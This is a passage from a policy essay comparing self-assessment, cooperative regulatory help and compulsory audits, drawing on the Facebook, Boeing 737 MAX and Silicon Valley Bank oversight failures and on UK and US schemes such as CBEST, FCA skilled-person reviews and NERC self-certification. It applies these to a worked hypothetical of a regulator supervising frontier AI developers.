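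The chemical industry later tightened its programme by replacing the codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that self-regulation programmes work when campaign groups or the threat of regulation discipline the members, and when someone impartial checks compliance.

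Responsible Care was a promise companies made to each other, without a regulator's advice or visits. Its results are evidence against self-assessment without outside support or enforcement, but they provide little evidence about whether a regulator's help would have worked.

### Does help work on its own?

Governments have run many programmes that offer help, but the results are hard to interpret. The federal workplace regulator's Voluntary Protection Programs officially recognise workplaces with good safety management. Members have far fewer injuries than the average for their industries, but Levine told Congress that this proves little, because a workplace must have a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in.

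Showing that members had improved would not be enough either. Levine asks us to imagine 100 firms with average injury rates that adopt the programme's methods, which in this example have no effect. Two years later, some of the firms have had fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members' records will show a clear improvement after they adopted the methods, because the figures leave out the firms that had bad luck.

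A Norwegian trial, reported in *Effects of the Labour Inspectorate Authority's regulatory tools on psychosocial and biomechanical work factors*, avoided this problem and tested help and inspection side by side. Researchers randomly assigned 96 municipalities to three groups. In the first, labour inspectors made their standard visits to home-care services. In the second, staff from these services raised problems at workshops, and the inspectors gave advice based on the law. The third was a control group. The researchers surveyed employees before the visits and workshops, and again six and twelve months later.

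*Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, by Garshol and Knardahl, found that neither approach had a statistically significant effect on employees' health or on sick leave certified by a doctor. Sick leave for muscle and joint problems fell somewhat in both groups and sick leave for psychological problems rose, but chance could explain either change. The inspected services complied better by their second inspection, but *The effect of the Labour Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on compliance*, by Garshol, Emberland and colleagues, found that this improvement was statistically significant only for the rules on psychosocial conditions, such as how employers deal with stress at work.

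The study could easily have missed a small difference between help and inspection, so it does not show that they are equally good. Sick leave also has many causes that an inspector cannot change. But this is the only one of these studies that assigned organisations at random to help or inspection, and it gives no reason to prefer either. It also shows that an organisation can follow more of the rules without its workers becoming healthier. The same could happen if an AI audit checked a developer's documents but not its filter.

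The Gujarat experiment does not settle the question either, since it compared two kinds of compulsory audit.

### A few rich companies and very rare harms

The firms in the California study had 34 workers on average. A frontier developer may have thousands, and enough lawyers to contest any finding. Its costs are also much larger. Suppose postponing a release to repair a filter would cost 50 million dollars or euros. The Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation would be too small to make disclosing the fault worthwhile, even if discovery were certain. A European fine of €600 million, the maximum in the earlier example, would make disclosure the less expensive choice once the chance of discovery passed about 8 per cent. Bad publicity and lost customers would add to both threats.

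Cooperation should be easier when a regulator supervises only a few companies, because the same people meet repeatedly and the regulator can get to know each company well. But the regulator also has fewer chances to deter others by punishing one company. Scholz cites an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience of American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that about 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would always disobey, and the other 75 per cent would comply if they saw the government punish the 5 per cent. This was an official's impression, and it describes thousands of firms. Among five frontier developers, there may be no habitual offender to punish, or the offender may be the company whose model the government uses.

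Tit for tat also depends on how much a company cares about the future. A developer that believes the next two years will decide who dominates the industry may place little value on good relations after that. In Scholz's example, a company that values the next round at 40 per cent of this one gains by evading even if the agency is certain to notice, since 2 × 0.4 is less than 1.

The company must also believe that the government will reward its cooperation. Scholz notes that after a disaster, agencies often crack down on every company, including those that have behaved well. The export control action over Anthropic's models in June 2026 may have weakened that belief among AI developers, since Anthropic was already cooperating with government testers.

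It would be very hard to repeat the California study for AI disasters. Suppose inspections halved a developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Researchers would need about 2,300 years of records from inspected developers, and as many from uninspected ones, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard. With five developers in each group, the study would take more than 450 years.

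More frequent events, such as leaks of attack code, would be easier to count, but only if developers reported comparable figures. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because American law made every large chemical plant, including those outside the programme, report its emissions in the same form. AI developers run different tests on different models and choose which results to publish. To find out whether its help was working, a regulator would first have to make them all report the same measurement and get someone to check it.

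Tit for tat is also weak against rare disasters, because a regulator that stays flexible until the first breach will lose at least one round to any company that cheats. In Scholz's example, the loss is 50 extra tons of pollution for a year, and the agency can be stricter the next year. But if the first breach lets thieves copy a model's weights, stricter enforcement will not recover the weights. A regulator could still begin with advice on most matters, but it would have to inspect how a company protects its models' weights before it had any reason to distrust the company.

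## How has each method failed?

Facebook went through both kinds of examination in the same years. Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner audited the company cooperatively in 2011 and 2012. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, ordered it to have outsiders assess its privacy programme every two years. Neither stopped Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, from obtaining data on tens of millions of users.

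Boeing employees certified much of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and two of the aircraft then crashed. Government examiners had recorded serious faults at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed.

### Facebook and its users' friends

Until 2014, someone who installed an app on Facebook could give it data about her friends as well as herself. This was the default setting, and Facebook did not tell the friends, according to The Irish Times' *2,000 EU internet connections ‘linked to US data scandal’*. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained to the Irish regulator about this in August 2011, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook privacy flaw was flagged with Irish regulator in 2011*.

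Ireland was responsible because Facebook's Irish subsidiary held the contracts with users outside the United States and Canada. The Data Protection Commissioner's *Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2011) describes an audit that lasted from October to December, with the company's full cooperation. Billy Hawkes, the commissioner, said the purpose of the audit was to help the company comply, not to decide whether it had broken the law.

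His auditors could check how the platform behaved. The Sociable reproduces their findings, which include two tests of the controls on apps. An app could not take more data than the user's consent and settings allowed, and it could not override a friend's restrictions on what apps could see. The settings worked in both tests, but the auditors found them inadequate. The easiest way for a user to keep her data from her friends' apps was to turn off all apps, which meant she could not use any herself. The auditors also thought Facebook relied too much on developers to follow its rules, even though it monitored them and acted against some who broke the rules.

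The Data Protection Commissioner re-audited Facebook the next year. In its report, *Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2012), the regulator called Facebook's response on policing developers "satisfactory". On friends' data, it said only that the company should "re-examine" the choice it gave users.

The regulator later said its position had been firmer. It told The Irish Times that it had considered this "third-party consent" problematic in 2011. According to Irish Legal News' *Facebook resisted Irish data protection clampdown in 2011*, it said that Facebook had continued to claim a lawful basis for the practice because the service was a social network. The two sides evidently disagreed about the law, which a cooperative audit cannot settle. Responsive regulation would have called for escalation at this point. The commissioner had the power to issue an enforcement notice but did not use it to stop the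 practice.

American officials could have read the same findings. Emails obtained by EPIC (2018), a privacy campaign group, show that Facebook sent FTC staff the re-audit on the day it came out. EPIC adds that the two regulators then signed an agreement to exchange information.

### What PwC assessed

The FTC's order covered Facebook's whole privacy programme. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that outside auditors would make sure Facebook and Google were keeping the promises in their privacy policies. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains why the assessments achieved much less than that.

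The companies chose attestation, a kind of examination in which management makes statements about what the company does and the assessor looks for evidence that they are true. In Gray's example, an assessor may confirm that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a more demanding auditor would try to set up an account with a weak password.

Facebook's privacy programme consisted of 61 controls and nine statements written by Facebook, according to letters that the company sent to the FTC (Facebook, 2015). The accounting firm PwC tested the controls. PwC says it examined management's assertion against "Company-specific criteria" in its *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), which covers the two years to February 2015 and which the FTC later released. A practice such as sharing friends' data by default could therefore pass as long as it was consistent with Facebook's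 own statements.

PwC also treated Facebook, not the FTC, as its client. When the FTC asked in 2015 how the assessment had dealt with companies that Facebook had bought, PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which forwarded it, though PwC offered to speak to officials directly. It said it had left out businesses that Facebook owned but that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's controls.

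In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC again used criteria specific to Facebook and found the company's privacy controls effective. According to CBS News, Facebook's executives had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had misappropriated user data. It is not clear from the report whether they told PwC. The FTC published the assessments with heavy redactions, so the public cannot tell what, if anything, PwC found out about friends' data.

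The Department of Justice gave a very different account of those years in its 2019 complaint, a copy of which EPIC (2019) published. It alleged that Facebook removed a disclaimer four months after the 2012 order became final, although the company was still sharing friends' data with developers, and that Facebook's settings misled users about how to prevent this. These are allegations from a case that Facebook settled, but they concern exactly what the assessments were supposed to check.

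### Too late for Cambridge Analytica

Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop giving developers data about users' friends, though existing apps could keep their access for another year. After that, Facebook privately let dozens of developers continue, some until June 2018, according to the Department of Justice.

The SEC (2019), the US financial markets regulator, dates the agreement between Cambridge Analytica and the academic who collected the data to June 2014. That was two months after Facebook's announcement and well within the extra year for existing apps. TheJournal.ie reported in 2018 that the affair had affected up to 87 million profiles. As many as 44,687 of them were Irish, and it traced these to just 15 Irish people who had installed the app:

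44,687 ÷ 15 ≈ 2,979 profiles per installation

If Facebook had cut off access to friends' data when the Irish re-audit came out in September 2012, the app could have collected data only from the people who installed it. The cooperative examiner found the important weakness in time but let Facebook leave it in place. PwC's assessment was legally compulsory, but it tested only whether Facebook's programme matched the company's own description of it.

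The FTC eventually acted, after newspapers exposed the affair and FTC staff investigated for a year. Facebook paid $5 billion. Among other things, the FTC (2019) alleged that the company had not done enough about apps it knew were breaking its rules. The Irish auditors had raised a similar concern in 2011 and then accepted Facebook's response.

The new order changed the rules for the assessor. According to the FTC's fact sheet, only the FTC and an independent committee of Facebook's board can approve or remove the assessor. Facebook must hand over all relevant privacy information, and the assessor must not rely solely on what management says. The assessor also meets the board committee in private and reports to the FTC.

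The first assessment under these terms was much more critical than PwC's favourable reports. According to MLex, the consulting firm Protiviti wrote 230 pages on a six-month period and reported "gaps and weaknesses" that needed substantial further work. Facebook had greatly enlarged its privacy programme by then, so the two firms were not examining the same thing. But the programme seems unlikely to have become worse, and the stricter terms are the most obvious explanation for the difference.

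They did not prevent every violation. The FTC later proposed to tighten the order again, alleging that Facebook had misled users about when inactive apps would lose access to their data. It said this began in 2018 and continued under the new order.

### Boeing's employees as inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can use it. The FAA has long delegated some of this work to manufacturers, because they have more engineers and know their own designs. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees worked in the unit that did this work for the FAA. Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. The FAA office that supervised the unit had about 45 people.

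The delegated work eventually included the safety assessment of MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input, and it relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House transport committee, describes several facts that did not reach the FAA officials who needed them. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a delay that Boeing concluded could be catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the result, but the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

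Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from about 0.6 degrees in the original design to up to 2.5 degrees in the final one. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. Part of the failure was therefore within the FAA, where staff who knew about the change did not tell colleagues who could have used the information.

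The training officials had relied on what Boeing told them when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials about the software. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022.

When Boeing surveyed its delegated inspectors in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees could have feared for their jobs, much as an outside auditor might fear losing a client.

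The FAA was also slow to act when it had more information. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a repair. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

Congress kept delegation but restricted it in a December 2020 law. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must review new and critical design features before delegating work on them. The FAA also approves the manufacturers' employees who act for it and assigns its own advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these employees' work can face penalties. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit of these employees to protect them, but that managers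 could still retaliate against them, for instance through pay.

The panel was finishing its work in January 2024 when a plug covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because the bolts that should have held it were missing. This was a manufacturing fault, so the reforms to design approval would not have caught it. The FAA responded by limiting production and putting more inspectors in the factories. It had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019. It let the company start issuing some of them again in September 2025, but only in alternate weeks.

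### The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank

Anthropic has compared METR's researchers inside the company to resident bank examiners. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had ample access and legal authority, but they did not get the bank to fix its problems in time.

The bank mainly served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover fully, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

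*Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, describes what the examiners knew and when.

| Date | What the examiners did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on how the bank planned for a shortage of cash, but still rated its cash management satisfactory |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
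| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's rating for governance and began preparing an informal enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modelled the risk from interest rates |
| March 2023 | Had not completed the agreement, or a planned lower rating for interest-rate risk, when the bank failed |

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day. By the morning of 10 March they had asked for another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank that morning. It had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, about three times as many as similar banks.

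The review criticises the examiners for not fully appreciating how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and for not making sure that the bank fixed problems quickly enough once they had identified them. It connects this to a change in the Federal Reserve's approach after Congress loosened the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018. Examiners felt they needed more evidence before they acted, and spent more time building a consensus.

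Barr favoured stricter rules, so his explanation suited his policy. The Federal Reserve was also investigating itself. But it published many of the examiners' normally confidential letters to the bank with the review, and their dates support the basic criticism, since the first findings on cash came sixteen months before the run.

The bank had also broken its internal limits on interest-rate risk several times since 2017. In 2022 it adopted more favourable assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank, which lowered its measured risk although its bonds stayed the same. An AI developer could similarly report a lower average leak by counting ten harmless requests for every split request.

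### Four kinds of failure

The three cases contain four different faults. Most of the examinations suffered from more than one.

| Fault | Where it occurred | How it could happen at the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Too little access | The FAA did not receive the result of the 2012 simulator test | The auditor never sees the log that records the split requests |
| Criteria written by the examined | PwC tested Facebook against Facebook's own statements | The safety framework does not mention split requests, so the company passes |
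| Accepting management's word | FAA training officials relied on Boeing's description of MCAS | Managers say that they have repaired the filter, and nobody tests it again |
| Findings without escalation | Irish auditors left friends' data to Facebook; bank examiners delayed enforcement | The auditor reports the leak, and the company releases the model on schedule |

Official inquiries mostly follow disasters, so these cases cannot show how often each fault occurs. If an examiner had persuaded a bank to sell its bonds in 2021, there would have been no inquiry into it. The cases are better evidence of how each fault works. In particular, they suggest that correcting one fault does not correct the others. For example, the bank examiners had the access that the FAA lacked, but this did not lead them to act sooner.

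An audit under the Illinois law could fail in all four ways. The auditor will measure the company mainly against its own framework, as PwC did. The auditor may also see only documents and have to rely on the company's statements for everything else, and cannot make the Attorney General act on the report.

The British and American testing institutes use their own criteria, so they avoid PwC's main weakness. They are closer to the Irish auditors, who found a real fault and left the company to decide what to do about it. But the institutes, like METR's team at Anthropic, lack the power to order a repair, which the Irish regulator had but chose not to use.

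Boeing's case most closely resembles plain self-assessment at a company where staff fear for their careers. As AI systems do more of the research at frontier developers, projects may increasingly outnumber the safety staff who review them, as Boeing's engineers outnumbered the staff of the FAA's office. A government that gave a developer's safety team formal authority to approve models on its behalf would be copying the FAA's arrangement with Boeing. It would need the protections that Congress added in 2020 and enough officials to check the team's work.

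### Where the comparisons break down

Bank examiners compare a bank with measures that the whole industry uses, such as how much cash it could raise in a month. The examiners of Silicon Valley Bank disagreed about urgency and lost time hesitating, but nobody disputed that a bond loses value when interest rates rise. An evaluator inside an AI company has no equivalent measure for the chance that a model will help with a cyberattack, so she may lose time arguing about whether a fault is serious at all.

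METR has one advantage over bank examiners because it can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, and customers, journalists and legislators can respond even if no regulator does. Bank examiners must keep their findings confidential, partly because publishing them could start a bank run, so Silicon Valley Bank's customers could not react to the examiners' warnings. An AI developer has no depositors who might all demand their money back in a day, so there is less reason to keep a bad finding secret.

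The aircraft comparison is weaker on timing. The FAA must approve an airliner before it can carry passengers, so a well-informed inspector could have stopped the 737 MAX by refusing to sign. American AI developers need no such approval to release a model. They can also change a model or its filter within days, while Boeing's design stayed largely the same for years after certification.

The problem at Facebook was a feature the company had built deliberately, and Schrems, an outsider, could describe it in a complaint. An AI developer may not know about a dangerous ability in its own model, so an examiner could avoid every mistake made in the Facebook case and still miss it.

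Regulators would also have less time to act. The Irish regulator had almost two years between its re-audit and the agreement to supply Cambridge Analytica with data, and the bank examiners had 16 months. The hypothetical company releases its model in three weeks. If officials took as long as the Federal Reserve did to prepare an enforcement agreement, the model would have been on sale for six months before the company had to sign one.

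## Can the two methods be combined?

A company's own staff know the most about its faults, but the cases of Facebook, Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank show why someone else has to check what the staff report and make the company act on it. Regulators of British finance and North American electricity already divide the work this way.

### An attack planned with the regulator

Since 2014 two British financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), have used a scheme called CBEST to test whether attackers could break into banks, insurers and other important financial firms. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm may go through CBEST because the regulator requests it as part of routine supervision, because the firm volunteers, or because it has had an incident.

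Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the regulator names the most important services, meaning those whose failure could hurt customers or the financial system. The firm proposes which computer systems support those services, and the two agree on what the attackers should try to do to those systems.

The firm then hires two companies from an accredited list. One spends about 10 weeks working out who might attack the firm and how. The other turns this into a plan and spends about 14 weeks preparing and carrying out attacks on the firm's live systems. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real intruder. If the testers get stuck, the firm can, with the regulator's agreement, help them past the obstacle so that they still have time to test the defences behind it.

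The regulator comments on the attack scenarios before testing starts and gets regular updates during the testing. The firm's contracts with the testers also entitle the regulator to the draft reports, which makes it harder for the firm to get a finding softened without the regulator noticing. Names, network addresses and similar details are removed before the regulator sees a report.

A CBEST assessment takes nine to 12 months on average and is "not a pass/fail test". The firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses found, the regulator suggests changes, and supervisors then track the fixes for six to 12 months or longer.

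Because the firm chooses its testers, CBEST has some of the weaknesses of an auditee-pays arrangement. Apart from accreditation, the Bank's main protection is that testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the firm has kept a weak system out of the test, warned its security staff or pressed for a better result. However, testers who want the firm to hire them again have a reason not to report it.

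The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* counts 469 successful tactics across 13 assessments, about 36 per firm. The count leaves out failed attempts, so it isn't a success rate. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms let staff keep passwords in spreadsheets, and some had helpdesks that barely checked who was calling.

The same firms had scored their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and they scored themselves above their targets in every area. A firm can be good at studying attackers but bad at stopping them, so both results can be true. But a regulator that had only the self-assessment scores would have had a much more favorable view of the firms.

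An AI regulator could copy most of this scheme. The regulator would name a danger, such as the chatbot helping users write attack code, and accredited testers would attack the invented company's live chatbot while only a few of its managers knew about the test. The process would have to be faster, since a company three weeks from a release cannot wait nine months for the result.

### A review the regulator orders and the firm pays for

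Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA order a review when it is concerned about a firm or wants further analysis. An outside expert, known as a skilled person, carries out the review. The FCA always sets the scope, and the firm pays.

The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* describes two ways to appoint the expert. The firm can propose a candidate and, if the FCA approves, sign the contract itself. Alternatively, the FCA can hire the expert directly, after considering technical ability, available staff and conflicts of interest.

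The FCA usually lets the firm propose the expert. In the year to March 2026 it ordered 31 reviews and appointed the expert itself in five of them, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. It ordered eight more reviews between April and June 2026 and did not appoint the expert itself for any of them.

The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million. The average hides a wide range. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) gives a total of about £625,000 for the three that concerned insurance, which leaves an average of about £2.9 million for the other 16:

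(£47.6m − £0.6m) ÷ 16 ≈ £2.9m

Those prices seem to influence firms that the FCA has not yet put under review. In Nazir's *Advice firms turn to early intervention*, Rekha Cooke, a partner at the law firm Kennedys, says more financial advice firms are fixing problems voluntarily to avoid a review. Her firm may well earn fees from advising on such fixes, and she gives an impression rather than a count. Still, responsive regulation would predict the behaviour she describes.

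This approach is useful for AI because it can give a firm a say in who examines it without letting the firm decide what they examine. If the invented company proposed an auditor who preferred reading policies to running tests, the regulator could still include tests of split requests in the audit's scope. It could also reject her, although the Gujarat experiment suggests it would be safer for the regulator to assign the auditor.

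### Self-assessment with the evidence attached

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards to keep the continent's power grid working, and six regional bodies check that electricity companies follow them. One of their tools is self-certification, which the consultancy Certrec and others call guided self-certification because the regulator tells the company what to check and how.

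MRO's *Understanding Compliance Self-Certifications* explains how this works in one of the six regions. By 1 December, MRO publishes the requirements it will ask about in the following year. It selects companies partly by how much risk they pose to the grid and notifies them in four batches. Each company assesses itself against MRO's instructions, fills in a worksheet and uploads its evidence to a secure store as unredacted original files. It must submit a worksheet even if it thinks a requirement does not apply. If it discovers that it has broken a standard, it files a finding against itself. If it does not reply, MRO opens a case for possible non-compliance.

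The regulator then checks the answers. In Texas, Texas RE's *Self-Certification Process* requires the company to name everyone who took part and lets officials repeat some of its work to see whether they reach the same conclusion. In the western region, WECC's *Self-Certification Overview and Instructions* allows for interviews and site visits. WECC opened one round on 10 February 2025, with answers due on 15 April, and aimed to review most of them within 90 days. ReliabilityFirst (2025), which covers 13 states and Washington, D.C., allows about 30 days for its review and 45 for its reply.

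Self-certification saves the regulator a lot of work, because the company gathers the evidence and does the first analysis. MRO's *Self-Certification* says self-certification sometimes replaces an audit for lower-risk requirements.

It is hard to tell how many faults self-certification uncovers. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* reports that the backlog of violations fell by nearly half that year and that just five cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 cases. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) reports that self-reported breaches of the infrastructure protection standards in the western region rose by 50 per cent in four years. None of these figures is specific to self-certification. The rise could also be a good sign, since WECC lists stronger internal controls among the factors that affect how often companies report themselves.

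The regional bodies can repeat a company's work because the standards specify what everyone should look for. AI has few requirements that precise. A regulator could begin with claims it can settle from records, such as whether the company tested split requests and who read the results.

### Trust but verify

*Trust but verify* is also the name of an approach to AI regulation that would give developers and public bodies similar roles. It comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer, Bateman and colleagues develop it in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation in Washington.

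Regulating AI too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. One proposed solution is a law that produces the evidence. Because developers have most of the technical expertise, the law would let them design their own safety practices, carry them out and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies would then verify the developers' claims about the risks and about how well the practices work. Legislators could use the results to write better rules later.

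Singer and colleagues see SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, as a first attempt at combining the two methods. So far it relies much more on trust than on verification, since it does not guarantee anyone access to a model. If verification starts years after disclosure, the evidence from those years will mostly be what developers chose to reveal, which is a poor basis for deciding whether stricter rules are necessary.

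The report partly accepts this. Singer and colleagues say California must improve its ability to evaluate developers, make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The state also has to decide how detailed a framework must be.

One contributor works at Transluce, which evaluates developers, and another moved to Anthropic, an AI developer, after finishing his work on the report. A third has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

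### One year under a combined system

Suppose a country gives a regulator the powers to do all this, and the invented company is one of ten developers it supervises. The regulator has an advisory team and a separate enforcement team. A public body assigns auditors from a list of accredited ones, and the developers pay for them through a levy.

| Month | Step | What triggers it | Who sees the findings |
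|---|---|---|---|
| January | Self-assessment on the regulator's template | The calendar, or a major release | The company and the advisory team; later, the assigned auditor |
| February | Cooperative review | A serious fault in the self-assessment, or a request from the company | The company and the advisory team; the enforcement team only if the company misses the deadline for a repair |
| June | Assigned audit of sampled claims | The calendar | The company's board and the whole regulator in full; the public in summary |
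| September | Unplanned audit | A serious incident, or a credible tip from an employee | The board and the whole regulator in full; the public in summary; other developers get a description of the fault |
| November | Order | A missed deadline or a false statement | Everyone |

The January template lists 60 claims for the company to support with original records. One claim is that at most one split request in 500 produces attack code. The company's log shows ten failures in 300 requests, so the company marks itself as failing and attaches the log. It plans to release the model in three weeks, and even a review as quick as ReliabilityFirst's would take about 30 days. The regulator has therefore listed a few answers, including this one, that trigger an immediate alert. An official phones the next day, and the managers postpone the release because they know the regulator could order them to.

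In February four officials spend two weeks at the company. The tester who found the leak shows them the split requests, and they suggest a filter that reads the whole conversation. The company installs it on the chatbot and tries 1,500 split requests without a failure. This gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ 1,500, or one in 500. The company releases the model in March.

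In June the assigned auditor checks the ten most important claims, including the one about the filter, and ten of the other 50, chosen at random. The chatbot's new filter blocks her own split requests. But she finds that managers approved two of the year's eight releases without reading the test results, although the company had claimed that they always read them. The company corrects its procedure.

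Each of those 50 claims had a 20 per cent chance of being in her sample. In the earlier calculation, the company disclosed a fault once it put the chance of discovery above 12 per cent. Her sample would be enough to make it honest about any one claim if she recognised a false one at least 60 per cent of the time, since 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The sample is less good at establishing that everything is in order. If three of the 50 claims were false, she would miss all three about half the time:

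(40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.50

In September a criminal breaks into a hospital's computers using code from the company's coding assistant, a separate product. The company reports the incident, and the public body sends a different auditor within days. She is allowed to examine any product the evidence leads to and to interview anyone. She finds that the coding assistant still uses the old filter. An engineer had asked in March whether it needed the new one, and nobody had replied. The regulator gives the company until the end of October to replace the old filter.

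The company misses the deadline because the new filter slows the assistant down and customers in a trial have complained about the delay. In November the enforcement team fines the company for missing the deadline and orders it to withdraw the assistant until an outside test confirms the repair. The team does not fine the company for the chatbot's fault in January, which the company had reported and repaired on time.

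The hospital was attacked even though the June audit was competent. The officials who visited in February were best placed to prevent the attack, but they would have needed to ask where else the company used the old filter. The Bank of England includes this step in CBEST, telling firms to use their findings to check systems outside the test.

### Are there enough people?

A combined system needs advisers, auditors and enforcement staff, and all of them need scarce skills that developers pay highly for.

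Sampling reduces the need for auditors considerably. Suppose that checking one developer's template takes eight weeks of one person's work and the cooperative review another eight. An assigned audit of 20 claims takes 60, and an unplanned audit takes 48, but only one developer in four needs one each year. The average developer then requires:

8 + 8 + 60 + (48 ÷ 4) = 88 weeks

Ten developers would require 880 weeks of work, or about 20 people who each work 44 weeks a year. If auditors checked all 60 claims, with the same amount of work per claim, the regulator and its auditors would need about 47 people. These figures are invented, and a real audit could easily take twice as long, but employing the 40 people needed in that case would still be possible.

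The electricity regulators also supervise many companies with few staff. ReliabilityFirst has about 100 employees for more than 330 companies, according to its *Impact Report 2025*. But it relies on settled standards, so its staff spend less time deciding what to measure.

Finding the right specialists is harder. Twenty people might include two who understand biological weapons and nobody who understands how a company trains its largest models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations work in consortia or hire each other's experts, and that an accreditation programme certify auditors at several levels and in particular specialities. These measures would make better use of existing experts, but training many new ones would take years.

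A strict accreditation programme will also leave fewer auditors to assign, but if the programme is lax, the list will be little evidence of an auditor's competence. The timing of CBEST tests already depends on when accredited testers are free. It would be a mistake to save staff by cancelling audits for companies that had a friendly review, since audits are the only routine check on what those companies said. The regulator could instead reduce the staff time needed for advice by publishing anonymised lessons from the faults it found at one developer. The Bank of England already does this with lessons from CBEST for firms that did not take part.

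### Could the company's candour be used against it?

In January, the hypothetical company gave the regulator a log of its failures. A cautious lawyer would have advised against this, because the enforcement team might later use the log as evidence against the company. If every developer followed the same advice, the regulator would learn very little from supported self-assessment.

Separating the audit and support teams helps. ReliabilityFirst audits and penalises electricity companies, but it also offers voluntary training visits, which it runs outside its compliance work. It made 71 of these visits in 2025, so companies evidently ask for help from an organisation that can punish them. It is unclear from this number whether they discuss their worst problems during the visits.

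A company would probably want a firmer promise than an organisation chart. The law could forbid the regulator to penalise a fault that the company reported in a cooperative review, as long as the company repaired it by the agreed date. This protection would never cover a false statement, and it would not stop an auditor from finding the same fault in the company's records and reporting it. The invented company would therefore have been protected from a penalty over the chatbot in January, but not over the coding assistant, which it had not mentioned.

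Advisers would also need permission to warn the enforcement team about an immediate danger. Developers may object that this exception could leave the rule with little effect, since almost any fault in a frontier model can sound dangerous. Lawmakers could narrow the exception to cases where the company refuses to take a temporary precaution, such as postponing a release.

Private lawsuits are harder to handle. The hospital's lawyers would want the January log, which shows that the company knew about the weakness in the old filter eight months before the attack. A legislature could keep the advisers' notes out of court, but if it also protected the log, a company could hide any record by showing it to the regulator. The sensible rule is to protect what people say in the review and leave existing records available to the courts. Some companies will then keep fewer records, so the template has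 to require the tests and the logs.

CBEST firms accept less favourable terms. Their supervisors see the results and can act on them, while the public sees only anonymised findings. This suggests that some companies will tolerate being open with a regulator if they are not named publicly, though a firm that needs the regulator's approval to do business may not feel free to refuse.

### Would a good result reassure people too much?

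After the audit in June, the company could truthfully have told the hospital that an independent auditor had tested its new filter. A buyer at the hospital might well have assumed that the test covered the coding assistant.

One remedy is to publish no overall verdict. CBEST does not award a pass, so a bank cannot advertise one. The summary of the June audit could also omit a verdict and state which product the auditor tested, which products she did not test, and what she found. Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings lapse automatically when the model or filter changes. The company would then have to stop citing the result until somebody has rechecked it.

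That would not help with the coding assistant, because nothing had changed since the audit. The auditor had never looked at the assistant. A list of every product that uses the audited safeguard, with the untested ones marked, would have been more useful to the hospital and might have prompted somebody at the company to answer the engineer's question.

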